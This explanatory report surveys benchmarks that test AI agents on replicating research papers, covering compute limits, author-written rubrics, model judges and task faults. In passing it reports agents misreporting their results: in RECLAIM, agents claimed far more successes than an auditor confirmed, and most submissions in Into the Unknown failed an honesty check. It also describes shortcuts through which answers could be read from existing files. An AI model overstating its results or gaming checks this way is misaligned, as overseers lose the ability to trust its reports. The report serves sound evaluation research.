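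Ye and colleagues save computing in another way. If a small part of an astrophysics paper, such as a standard simulation, needs a lot of computing, the authors supply the intermediate data and the tasks leave that step out. The agent can then try to reproduce the original result at full scale, but the tasks don't test whether it could have run the simulation. This works well when the omitted step is routine, but it would work badly for a machine learning paper whose contribution is a new way of training, since the training most needs testing.

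### How high the ceilings are

Five of the projects set an explicit limit on how much time or memory a paper's experiments may need. The table's last column uses RECLAIM's conversion factors where the builders name a GPU.

| Benchmark or study | Ceiling | What has to fit | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | 96 H100-hours | The match target | 96 |
| FIRE-Bench | 24 hours on hardware such as an 80 GB A100 | The core experiments | 7.7 |
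| ReplicationBench | Under 6 hours on a 4-core computer with one GPU | The core contributions, apart from steps for which the authors supply data | Depends on the GPU |
| CORE-Bench follow-up study | Under 45 minutes on a 48 GB A40 | All the results chosen from the paper | 0.11 |
| ResearchGym | 24 GB of GPU memory, or no GPU at all | The experiments | No fixed number |

RECLAIM's ceiling is more than 800 times as high as the follow-up study's, which makes sense given their different purposes. Nadgir and colleagues were timing people in sessions of up to three hours, so participants couldn't spend most of a session waiting for a GPU. Their 45-minute ceiling also excludes downloads, software installation and the agent's reasoning time. Ye and colleagues likewise wanted to keep agents from spending most of an attempt waiting for code to finish.

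Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to run ResearchGym without a cluster. They point out that some benchmarks need far more hardware. For example, RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, can take 640 GB of GPU memory, the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs.

A memory limit and a time limit exclude different papers, so most builders will need both. A language model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up two bytes per parameter, so 24 GB can hold at most about 12 billion parameters, and training needs several times as much memory as storing the model. A 24 GB limit therefore rules out a study that runs a 70-billion-parameter model for five minutes, but alone it would allow a reinforcement learning experiment that runs on a small GPU for three weeks. To avoid this problem, ResearchGym's builders also checked by hand that the experiments would run in a realistic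 time. A limit in GPU-hours alone could allow a paper whose model doesn't fit on the available GPU.

PaperBench is missing from the table because its hardware filter limits only the number of machines. A single machine can have eight A100 GPUs, and a day on such a machine is equivalent to about 61 H100-hours. The same work would take about 20 days on the single A10 that OpenAI gave its agents, even if it fitted into memory. A paper could therefore pass the filter and still be impossible to reproduce in full on that hardware. Starace and colleagues don't restrict the computing that other evaluators may provide, so anyone comparing PaperBench scores needs to know which GPU each agent had.

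### How the ceilings bias the selection

A limit on computing need makes a benchmark less representative of the research it draws on, and so does the way builders choose papers below that limit. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the 200 papers for their audit by first taking those that needed the least computing within each band of computing need. In the lowest band, the 13 papers with code, data and weights came from the 9% of 148 candidates with the lowest estimates. The 13 papers without weights were all estimated to need zero H100-hours, while the median for the 215 candidates without weights was 1.

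Other parts of the procedure raised the pool's computing need. The builders also took papers from the bands that need more computing, which are less common at the conference. As a result, the median need in the audit pool was 14.78 H100-hours, compared with 3.95 for all eligible papers. The pool therefore has too many papers with high computing needs, but within most bands its papers need unusually little computing, so it is hard to say whether RECLAIM's scores are too high or too low for the conference as a whole.

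Average estimated computing needs also differ between RECLAIM's three tiers, at about 4 H100-hours in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. None of the Run papers needs more than 32 H100-hours, while eight of the 33 Reimplement papers do. Part of the drop in success when code is missing could therefore come from the larger experiments.

Agents did much worse on the RECLAIM papers that needed more computing. The average score was 4.80 out of 10 in the lowest band, 3.55 in the middle one and 2.54 in the highest, where only one of 48 attempts succeeded. Some of this is because the highest band has no papers from the Run tier. But if agents had matched their overall success rate in the Retrain and Reimplement tiers, about seven of those attempts would have succeeded. The band has only 12 papers, each tried by four agents, so a few unusually difficult ones could account for much of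 the gap. Still, the result fits Salunkhe and colleagues' proposed explanation that papers needing more computing tend to be more complex and more often require a full training run.

### What this means for large-scale training

Large-scale training is the most important kind of research that these ceilings leave out. FIRE-Bench explicitly excludes it. RECLAIM has the highest ceiling, but by the rule of thumb above, its 96 H100-hours are only enough to train a language model of about 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The leading language models take millions of H100-hours to train.

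Papers about larger models can still get into a benchmark if the weights are public. One RECLAIM target is the score of a 1.8-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reproducing that score should take an estimated 18 H100-hours. By the same rule of thumb, training a model of that size would take about 270 H100-hours, nearly three times the ceiling. An agent that hits the target has shown that it can evaluate the model correctly, which is useful, but it hasn't trained one. A benchmark can therefore include papers about large-scale training without testing whether agents can do such training.

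Some of the results should carry over to work on large models, which also requires an agent to understand the method, write correct code and notice when a result looks wrong. Researchers usually try ideas on small models before paying for a large run, so an agent that does small experiments well could already do much of the preparatory work.

But some difficulties appear mainly at large scale. The agent has to split the work across many machines, recover when one of them breaks and recognise early that training is becoming unstable. Mistakes also matter far more. An agent can fix a bug in a small experiment and start again the same afternoon, but it may get only one or two attempts at a run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. None of the five ceilings is high enough to test these difficulties.

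The drop in RECLAIM's scores suggests that success rates on papers that need little computing overestimate success on those that need more, even below 96 H100-hours. Any estimate of how much further success rates would fall on a run a thousand times larger would be a guess. Builders could learn more by reporting scores separately for each level of computing need, as Salunkhe and colleagues do, and by adding a few tasks well above their usual computing limit. Even five or ten such tasks, each comparing two training methods, would provide some direct evidence, though a single attempt at each could cost thousands of dollars.

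## Defining the requirements with the original authors

Once a paper passes the screening, someone has to turn it into a list of requirements. For PaperBench, OpenAI's engineers did this with one author of each paper. Starace and colleagues call it the most time-consuming part of building the benchmark. It also limited the choice of papers, because each one needed an author willing to help.

### Finding authors who can help

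The team narrowed the list of papers before contacting anyone. One filter removed a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial labs or certain countries. It would remove an eight-author paper if six authors had such affiliations, but not if only five did. Papers by mixed teams could therefore stay in, and OpenAI needed help from only one author per paper.

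The team contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed. Someone had already read each paper to check that it was suitable, so a builder who follows the same steps should expect to read roughly two papers for each one that ends up in the benchmark. Contacting authors earlier would save some of this reading, but the builder would then be asking for help with papers that might still fail the checks.

### From first draft to sign-off

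Two research engineers drafted each rubric. They began with the broadest outcome, that an agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and divided it into individual contributions, then into smaller and smaller outcomes. They stopped when they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each remaining item in less than 15 minutes. For example, one such item requires the agent to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with the settings listed in a particular section.

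The items below a branch have to cover everything the branch requires, because the judge grades only the smallest items. If the engineers forget an important step, an agent can skip it and still get full credit.

The draft went through several rounds of internal review before the author saw it. Under a formal agreement with OpenAI, the author then checked that the requirements were correct and answered questions about the paper's methods and results, often over several rounds. The engineers put the author's clarifications in the addendum, and the process ended with a final sign-off.

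Having engineers write the first draft saves the author's time and makes the 20 rubrics more alike. It probably also makes omissions harder to catch, because people notice a wrong item more easily than a missing one. Some rubrics are also very long. The median has 192 requirements, but the one for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations has 1,963. Of these, 1,815 are execution requirements, many of which repeat the same steps for different combinations of settings. An author can check the pattern without reading every line, but would then probably miss a mistake in a single line.

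### What an author can settle

An author can supply details that the paper leaves out. For example, one of PaperBench's reinforcement learning requirements is to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. Someone who knew only the number of bins might reasonably put an equal number of rewards in each, and would fail the requirement. Even the full wording doesn't settle where to put a rescaled reward of exactly 1, which gives 32, a 33rd value if the bins are numbered from 0. Whoever wrote the original code can check how it handled those rewards.

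Such gaps are common. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each requirement in PaperBench's public release, including the development papers, with the text of its source paper. The model decided whether the paper fully specified what an agent would need, specified part of it or didn't mention it.

| Type of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
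|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Execution | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Result match | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Missing settings, such as learning rates, were the most common gap, at 26% of the total. Vague descriptions made up another 22%. Papers were especially poor at explaining how to obtain datasets, with only 5.4% of those requirements fully specified. They also often named a measure without explaining how to compute it.

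These figures probably overstate how hard the papers are to replicate. An agent with a web browser can find many datasets that the papers don't link to, and 13% of the gaps were cases where the paper only referred the reader elsewhere for the details. The labels also come from a model, which was highly confident in only 64% of them. And because authors helped to write the requirements, some may cover details that only the authors knew. An outsider working from the paper alone would have written fewer such requirements, and the measured gap would have been smaller.

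Authors also help decide what is out of scope. PaperBench's general instructions exclude experiments that appear only in an appendix, but the main text can contain side experiments too, or steps that depend on something an outsider can't get. An author can judge whether the paper's argument still holds without them.

Task creators and authors also need to decide how much each part of the paper matters. In PaperBench, a requirement's weight reflects its importance relative to the items next to it, which may have little to do with its difficulty. Setting up a simulator might take an agent hours but deserve little weight, while a short comparison of two methods might deserve a lot because it is central to the paper. Starace and colleagues relied on authors for these choices but acknowledge that many other versions of each rubric would be equally valid.

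### How the answers reach the agent and the judge

The people who attempted PaperBench tasks for comparison got the same addendum as the agents, so neither group had an information advantage. The judge also sees the addendum.

For some papers, the judge gets a second addendum with reference information that helps it grade more accurately. The agent never sees this addendum, which is useful when the information would reveal part of the answer. Suppose an author explains that a correct implementation produces a curve that dips before it rises. This would help the judge recognise a good result, but an agent that knew it could adjust its code until the curve had the right shape.

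If a paper leaves out a setting such as the learning rate, the builder should either put it in the agent's addendum or have the requirement accept any sensible value. If the setting is only in the judge's addendum, the agent has to guess and the judge marks most guesses wrong.

With hundreds of requirements per paper, builders can easily leave in some that depend on details the agent cannot know. They could look for these by repeating Liu and colleagues' check with the addendum included. Any requirement still marked "absent" would need a clarification or looser wording.

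### How much work it takes

Starace and colleagues estimate that each PaperBench rubric, including its addendum, took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. They found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, so hiring more people was not an easy solution.

Detailed rubrics are worth the money when a study will grade many attempts. If each rubric takes 50 hours, 20 of them take 1,000 hours, which costs $100,000 at $100 an hour. At the same rate, Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours, or $1,200, to grade one attempt. Their model judge costs about $66 per attempt but needs the rubric. If an expert could grade equally well without a rubric, the savings from using the judge would cover the cost of the 20 rubrics after roughly 90 attempts. OpenAI made 646 attempts in its first experiments, but a one-off study with a dozen attempts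 would not recover the cost.

In a small study, authors can simply judge the finished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this in two case studies, where the original authors reviewed papers written by agents. Authors who see the finished work can recognise a good approach that nobody thought of beforehand. But every new agent needs another review, and reviewers may change their standards after seeing what an agent produced. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* compares author-derived rubrics to preregistration in the social sciences, where researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data.

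### ReplicationBench: authors as task writers

Authors had a larger role in ReplicationBench, the astrophysics benchmark. Ye and colleagues invited authors in several astrophysics communities to submit papers, and approached other authors to make the set of papers more varied. They asked permission to use each paper and accepted it only if one of its authors would work closely with them. Most of the tasks were written by an author of the paper being replicated.

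ReplicationBench required much less writing than PaperBench. It has 111 tasks for its 20 papers, or between five and six per paper, while PaperBench averages 416 requirements per paper. In each task, the agent must produce one or more numbers, which a program compares with the published values. For example, the answer to one task is 864,268, the number of stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope that have reliable distances and measured speeds and lie within 250 parsecs of the Sun in the plane of the galaxy.

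Authors also supplied their source code, any private data the task needed and a tolerance for each answer. Tolerances are hard for an outsider to set. In one task, the agent has to find three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses and give a range of uncertainty for each, which makes nine numbers. The analysis uses random samples, so two correct programs can give slightly different answers, and an author who has run it many times knows roughly how much the answers vary. The agent gets credit only if all the numbers fall within tolerance.

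Each task also has a difficulty rating based on how long it would take an expert who hadn't written the paper, from 1 for a few minutes to 9 for several weeks. Ye and colleagues gave the contributors detailed guidance but concede that the ratings and how contributors divided papers into tasks still vary. PaperBench's internal reviews probably did more to keep its requirements consistent.

After the attempts, authors and other experts also read through what the agents had done and found steps that the agents had left out or simplified for lack of specialist knowledge. Ye and colleagues note that people outside the field might not spot such errors. A numerical answer would usually show that something had gone wrong, but not which step had caused it.

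### Into the Unknown: criteria for unfinished research

For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists to set criteria for research that nobody had done yet. The benchmark has 15 problems from ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or used to work at US Department of Energy laboratories. Each problem starts from one of the scientist's papers. The agent gets that paper's code and data and has to write a follow-up paper.

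Lee and colleagues asked each scientist to suggest a follow-up to their own paper that was unpublished, as far as the scientist knew, but could be publishable if done well. They also asked what a submission would have to achieve for the scientist to count it as a success. One scientist proposed measuring how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Another wanted a faster way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment.

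A language model turned the answers into a task description and two rubrics. The scientists then made 112 edits, about seven per problem. One rubric covers the scientist's conditions for success and the files the agent must submit. The other covers honesty, such as whether each number in the paper matches the recorded results. The task description separates what the agent must keep fixed from what it may change, such as the method.

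In Lee and colleagues' design, the agent knows all the conditions it must meet, because they wanted the difficulty to come from doing the research rather than from hidden information. PaperBench's agents don't see the rubric, partly so that they can't tailor their work to it. The two designs therefore test somewhat different skills, even though scientists helped to set the standard in both.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 84% of the rubric items on success and required files, but none of its 15 papers satisfied every item. Some failures were about records rather than science. For example, 128 submissions had inadequate files or records, such as no plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed one of the scientific targets set by the scientist.

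Failure on one of these follow-ups is harder to interpret than a failed replication, where a published result at least suggests the task is possible. Nobody had carried out the follow-ups, so some of the conditions may be impossible to meet. A scientist's belief that an idea will work is useful evidence, but many good ideas fail when someone tries them. Unpublished problems do help builders who worry about contamination, because agents could search the internet freely when there was no known published answer to find.

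### Willing authors are a selected group

Authors who volunteer several rounds of feedback are probably more confident than average that their work will replicate. They may also write more clearly and keep better records. If so, agents will score higher on their papers than on typical ones. The 75% filter adds another bias by removing papers written mostly at companies that are unlikely to cooperate. Those companies may do more of the compute-heavy research, which the hardware filter also tends to remove.

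ReplicationBench depends even more on volunteers, since many of its authors answered an open call and all had to share their code. Into the Unknown included a paper only if it could recruit one of that paper's first or last authors.

This is a good reason not to treat a score as an estimate for all machine learning papers. The problem affects comparisons between agents less, because they all attempt the same papers. RECLAIM avoids it by working without authors.

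Builders who work with authors can measure part of the bias. They have a list of the people they contacted, so they can compare papers whose authors agreed to help with papers whose authors didn't, by topic, computing need and whether the code is public. They could also write requirements for a few papers in the second group and see whether agents do worse on them. That comparison would need care, because requirements written without an author might be harder or easier to meet regardless of the paper.

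### Authors may favour their own route

There is often more than one way to get a result. An author who remembers using a particular library or order of steps may want to require it, and an agent that does something equally good would then lose credit. Authors also have an interest in how the benchmark treats their paper, so they might give too much weight to the contribution they are proudest of, or set generous tolerances so that more replications succeed.

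Weights can change the score for the same work a lot. Suppose an attempt earns 80% of the credit for implementing the methods and 10% for matching the results. It scores 62.5% if the methods have three times the weight of the results, and 27.5% if the weights are reversed.

PaperBench's procedure somewhat limits the influence of the author's preferences, because the engineers write the first draft and the author mostly corrects their reading of the paper. Some of these preferences are legitimate. If a paper proposes a new training method, an agent that reaches the same accuracy with a different method hasn't replicated the paper. It is hard to separate such essential choices from the author's habits. Lee and colleagues' division between what must stay fixed and what the agent may change is a good way to do this, and it would work equally well for replication.

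Only one author gave input on each PaperBench rubric, so the published scores can't show how much another author's weights would have changed them. To test this, a co-author could set new weights for the same requirements, and the builders could recalculate the old scores without rerunning or regrading any agent. If the agents' ranking changed, users would know not to rely on small differences in score.

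### An addendum makes the task easier than the paper alone

An addendum gives the agent some of the author's knowledge that isn't in the paper, and makes the task smaller by excluding parts of the paper. Researchers who try to replicate a new paper usually don't have this help, though they can email the authors.

Deciding what to do when information is missing is also a research skill. Having to shrink experiments leaves tasks underspecified, and Falck and colleagues call this underspecification a key feature because it teaches agents to make the kind of decisions that open-ended research requires.

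When a test grades hundreds of exact details, it seems fairer to supply the ones missing from the paper, so that the score depends less on lucky guesses.

Some evidence also suggests that extra information doesn't make such tasks easy. Many ReplicationBench tasks spell out the procedure in detail, yet the best model that Ye and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged only 22%. Agents sometimes carried out a simplified version of the procedure even when they had the complete one. Liu and colleagues gave agents the same research either as a paper with its official code or as a reorganised package designed for agents. The package raised reproduction success from 57.4% to 64.4%. Both groups had code to work from, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much an addendum would help, but many attempts still failed with the better information.

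The effect would be easy to measure by running the same agent with and without the addendum. Builders would have to leave out-of-scope parts ungraded in both conditions, or the agent without the addendum would waste time on work that earns no credit.

### Authors can be wrong about their own work

Starace and colleagues don't expect the official code for PaperBench's papers to earn a perfect score, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. This weakens the case for treating authors as the final authority. An author may sincerely describe a method that differs from what the code did, especially a year or more after the experiments.

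Conflicts between a paper and its code are another reason to ask the original authors. An outsider can see such a conflict but may not be able to resolve it. For the RECLAIM paper whose script used a setting of 0.5 where the text gives 0.9, an author could check old logs to find out which value produced the published result.

How much authors add beyond their code depends on the question. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent the papers and official code, it scored 67.8% on questions about implementation and configuration. With the reorganised package it scored 92.6%, so most of the missing answers were probably in the authors' files but hard to find, and a patient outsider could recover many of them. Authors add more when deciding which results matter most, because code is much less help there.

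The surest way to test whether an agent can meet every requirement is to have someone else do the work first, because neither an author's approval nor working code proves it. In *PRBench* (2026), a physics benchmark, experts reproduce each paper from start to finish, and a verifier compares their results and code with the publication. The experts' version then becomes the reference for grading.

Checking published numbers by rerunning the experiments might exclude many of them. *ReproBridge* (2026) selected 1,463 measurements from 36 machine learning papers and kept the 1,029 that had verified reruns compatible with the published score. The other 30% would make unreliable targets for an agent, though they aren't necessarily wrong, since a rerun can fail for many reasons. Rerunning everything in a PaperBench paper would add a lot of computing to a process that already takes weeks. A builder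 could instead rerun the few results that carry the most weight and ask the author about any that don't match.

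## Defining the requirements without the authors

Working with authors becomes impractical as a benchmark grows. If the requirements for one paper take 50 hours, 100 papers take 5,000 hours, and 2,000 papers would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. PaperBench's team contacted 42 authors to recruit 20, so a benchmark of 100 papers would need about 210 invitations at the same rate. Builders who want a new edition every year would have to repeat all this work, and the papers would get older while they did it.

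A language model is the obvious substitute for a paper's authors, and OpenAI tried this while building PaperBench. Starace and colleagues found that models such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 were excellent at helping people understand and summarise papers, but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to end, even after a lot of work on the prompts. The models' drafts were also hard to correct because the rubrics are so complex.

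Builders have since managed without authors mainly by asking a model to pick out one result, list a few claims or fill in some general criteria, which is simpler than breaking a paper into hundreds of small requirements. This can work partly because a more reliable judge needs a less detailed rubric, as Starace and colleagues anticipated. PaperBench's judge read a selection of files and marked one small item at a time. Newer judges can explore all the files, run code and recompute a score, so they can work from broader criteria.

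Models have also improved, but they may still need help to write a PaperBench-style rubric. In October 2026, the scientists working with Lee and colleagues made 112 edits to a model's drafts for 15 research problems.

### Reducing a paper to one checked result

RECLAIM needs only one match target per paper, so the model has much less to do. Salunkhe and colleagues gave 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers to a classifier agent built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7. For each paper, the agent read the source text and any supplementary files, since some authors release their code only there. It extracted the central claim, chose the match target and checked whether the code, data and model weights were available. A link counted only if the agent could open what it pointed to.

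| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Random sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers | 1,000 |
| The agent could fully verify the paper | 687 |
| The paper has experiments and nothing essential is inaccessible | 620 |
| Builders selected the paper for a human audit | 200 |
| Released benchmark | 100 |

The first step excluded 313 papers because the agent could not fully verify them. If many of these have messy or unusual releases, the papers in the benchmark have tidier releases than the conference's papers as a whole.

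An independent audit suggests that the agent's overall estimate of code availability is about right. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 empirical papers from the same conference and could not retrieve code for 13. About 14% of RECLAIM's fully verified empirical papers had no released code. However, a sample of 100 could easily be several percentage points off, and similar totals don't show that the agent was right about each paper.

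People therefore checked the evidence behind every availability judgement in the pool of 200 papers. They rejected papers that needed a paid service or whose files were inaccessible. The pool was twice as large as the final benchmark, so they could replace a rejected paper with another that had been through the same audit.

Salunkhe and colleagues also reviewed every other field the model had extracted, including the match targets, before freezing the dataset. This review takes the place of an author's sign-off. An outsider can confirm that a number appears in the paper and belongs to the stated experiment, but will find it harder to know whether the authors would have chosen that experiment to represent their claim.

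MiniMax-M2.7 was also one of the four agents tested on the finished benchmark. It had the lowest average score, 3.03 out of 10, compared with 5.13 for the best agent, so choosing the targets doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage. But its weak performance is another reason to have people check how it read the papers.

RECLAIM uses the same grading rubric for every paper, and the builders froze it before grading began. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's final report as unverified and traces each reported number back to the run that produced it. An agent that copies a number from the paper or hardcodes it scores zero. This checking is justified because agents claimed success in 128 runs and the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs.

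To test the auditor, three people divided up the 396 runs that had started and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the paper agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.82. This shows that the auditor applies the rubric much as a person would, but not that the match targets are well chosen, because the people used the same targets.

Fixing a target in advance still makes the verdict depend less on the judge's taste. Salunkhe and colleagues cite the evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole research papers, as an example of what can happen without a fixed target. Different judge models rated between 14% and 82% of its papers as comparable to human work.

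RECLAIM gives its agents the target but not the experimental configuration behind it, which they have to find in the paper. Some of the 46 runs that carried out the wrong experiment may have followed a different but reasonable reading of the text. An author could have said whether those experiments were just as good.

### Letting a model write the rubric

Falck and colleagues needed hundreds of tasks because they wanted to train an agent as well as test one. Their benchmark of blanked-out figures, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, published between 1990 and 2026.

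Models do most of the construction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds each results figure and its caption, draws a box around the figure and checks the box. The figure is then permanently blanked out. People inspect every task and discard the bad ones, for instance if part of the figure is still visible or the model picked the wrong caption.

Claude Opus 4.7 then writes a rubric for each task from a short set of general instructions. It doesn't see the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim rather than on details such as the range of an axis. Every rubric covers five things:

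- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The judge is a coding agent running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to look through the files and full work record of the agent being graded and compare the new figure with the original, and it can also rerun the code in that time. It scores each of the five dimensions from 0 to 1, and the average is the score for the attempt.

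This arrangement avoids deciding how much each part of a paper matters, which the papers' authors helped to do for PaperBench. But equal weighting is also a choice and can be a poor one. An attempt that scored 0 for integrity and 1 for everything else would get 0.8 overall, while RECLAIM's auditor would give zero for a serious violation.

Falck and colleagues compared the judge with people who had a PhD or were working towards one. Twenty participants produced 117 rankings, each putting three or six attempts at a task in order from best to worst. To measure how well two rankings agree, the team used Kendall's τ:

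τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 is what random ordering gives on average, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. The comparison also included a simpler judge that used the same model with one general prompt for all tasks instead of a separate rubric for each.

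| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, and the separate rubrics improved agreement by just 0.04. But the team picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. People also agreed with each other only 65% of the time, which limits how well any judge could match them.

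The rubrics made the judge much more consistent. Averaging three gradings with a rubric gave as little noise as averaging eight without one. Consistency helps in training because an agent learns very little from noisy scores, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

A second study gives somewhat better evidence. Falck and colleagues selected 41 attempts by Faraday, the agent they had trained on Replica, that the judge had rated much better than those of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. People ranked Faraday above both in 29 of them, compared with about 14 expected by chance. People therefore usually agree with the judge when its ratings differ widely. As Falck and colleagues point out, this study can't show which agent people would prefer on average. Faraday's reported lead over Claude, 6% on the test tasks, comes from the same kind of judge whose ratings Faraday was trained to raise.

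At the end, the team did show four papers' authors how Faraday had replicated one of their figures. They praised several parts but said that some simplifications made no sense, including a test problem that was "probably too easy". An author can spot this kind of mistake quickly, but it might pass under a rubric that rewards sensible scaled-down experiments.

### Extracting claims from a whole conference

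The largest replication effort to define its requirements without the authors is the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, which ended on 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised it with alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They published 6,816 logbooks, about three per paper, and the project covered 35,908 extracted claims.

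According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participants' agents, a script took a list of a paper's major claims and created a page for each in a public logbook. The agent recorded its commands, output and findings on the page for the claim it was testing. It could use the official code if there was any, and otherwise had to attempt its own version.

A model judge gave a verdict on each claim. According to Hugging Face, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale "toy" reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants therefore had no reason to favour agreeing with the paper. The organisers told the judge not to trust the assessment of success in the logbook, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that they also rechecked every claimed falsification.

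The rules allowed a participant to replace a closed model with a similar open one and still get credit for a full reproduction, as long as the model wasn't the paper's research contribution. This made it possible to include papers that PaperBench and RECLAIM would exclude. But without the authors to decide whether the replacement changed the claim, the participant had to argue that the two models were comparable, and the judge had to assess the argument.

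Abid reports that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested, and participants fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%. These figures aren't success rates for ICML as a whole, because participants chose which papers to attempt and many claims remained inconclusive for lack of data, code or a large enough test.

The challenge found real errors. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and in another case padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long) had distorted an evaluation. When the organisers contacted authors about such findings, several confirmed them and began corrections. Other supposed falsifications were wrong.

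Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A comment under a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, shows how this could happen. In an informal recount of the public verdicts, the commenter found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These claims came from 240 papers, which is very close to Abid's 242.

One of the commenter's examples is a mathematical claim about a parameter that can take values up to and including two-thirds. ProCreations tested exactly two-thirds, with networks of 60 widths, and found that the claim failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values at three widths and saw a miss at 0.66, but attributed it to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim as verified. Both of the judge's verdicts were reasonable given the evidence in the logbook.

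An extracted claim is therefore only part of a requirement, because it doesn't specify which experiment would settle it. A builder could have avoided this conflict by stating in advance that the test must include the endpoint. RECLAIM's match targets do specify the experiment, but they required a human review of 200 papers, and doing the same for 2,226 would be much more work.

### Finding faulty tasks after release

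Requirements written without the authors are likely to contain some mistakes, and builders may not notice them until agents are good enough to expose them. CORE-Bench got its answers by running the papers' code and recording the output, a seemingly safe method that didn't require asking authors. Nadgir and colleagues still found 15 errors in its hardest set of 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and badly worded questions. They also found 20 tasks that allowed a shortcut.

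These faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents failed too early to run into them. A wrong reference answer makes no difference if every agent gets stuck installing the software. Once an agent can finish the task, it may give the right answer and be marked wrong, or find the answer in a file that was there before it ran anything.

Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the agents' logs. In failed attempts, they looked for signs that the agent had in fact solved the task. In successful ones, they looked for mistakes in how the agent had run the code or calculated its answer. In all attempts, they checked whether the agent could have read the answer from an existing file. People then read the logs of every failed attempt and every attempt the models had flagged.

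One round of this may not be enough. For a second set of tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, the team began with 30 candidates, removed 12, edited eight and added six. Another 12 agent runs on the resulting 24 tasks exposed more errors, and the team removed five more tasks. Nadgir and colleagues still expect to find problems, because a log search finds only the kinds of fault someone thought to look for.

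Rerunning the code before release is a useful check, but a few runs can miss an unstable answer, as happened with the CORE-Bench task on which three runs had agreed. If a program gives its usual answer 80% of the time, the chance that three runs all give it is 0.8³, or 51%, so the check would miss the problem about half the time. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%. A builder can't do this check for papers without released code.

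These faults are a particular problem for a benchmark that changes its papers every year. New papers reduce contamination but introduce new faults, and the next edition may arrive before anyone has found them. Before releasing each edition, builders could run the strongest agents they can afford on it and read the logs for faulty tasks. RECLAIM's runs cost $12.21 each on average, so running similar agents once on all 100 papers would cost about $1,200. The strongest models would cost more but would be more likely to get far enough to reach the faults.

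### When a faithful attempt misses the target

The most serious drawback of leaving out the authors is that builders often can't explain a near miss. In 76 RECLAIM runs, a faithful version of the experiment gave a result outside the tolerance, and the cause could be the agent, chance or the paper.

Of these runs, 24 were in the Run tier, 37 in Retrain and 15 in Reimplement, and the causes may differ by tier. Agents in the Run tier can usually evaluate the released model weights, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation there. Differences in software or between the paper and its release are more plausible. In the Retrain tier, the agent has to train the model again, so an unlucky random start or a training setting that the paper omits could be enough to make it miss a narrow target.

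Errors and omissions by authors are common enough to explain many of the misses. Iversen and colleagues had a language model agent compare NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code, and it found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. It rated 388 as medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings and judged only 10% to be incorrect or trivial. Most discrepancies were missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code. A published result can be correct despite such a difference, but an agent that follows the text exactly may run a different experiment from the one that produced the result.

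Salunkhe and colleagues also found seven papers in RECLAIM that gave a different setting from the released configuration file or model description.

The uncertainty is large compared with the benchmark's main result. The auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 runs, or 18%. If the agents also did everything right in all 76 faithful misses, the total would be 149 runs, or 37%. The true figure is probably in between. Targets that nobody can reach also make good and bad agents look more alike.

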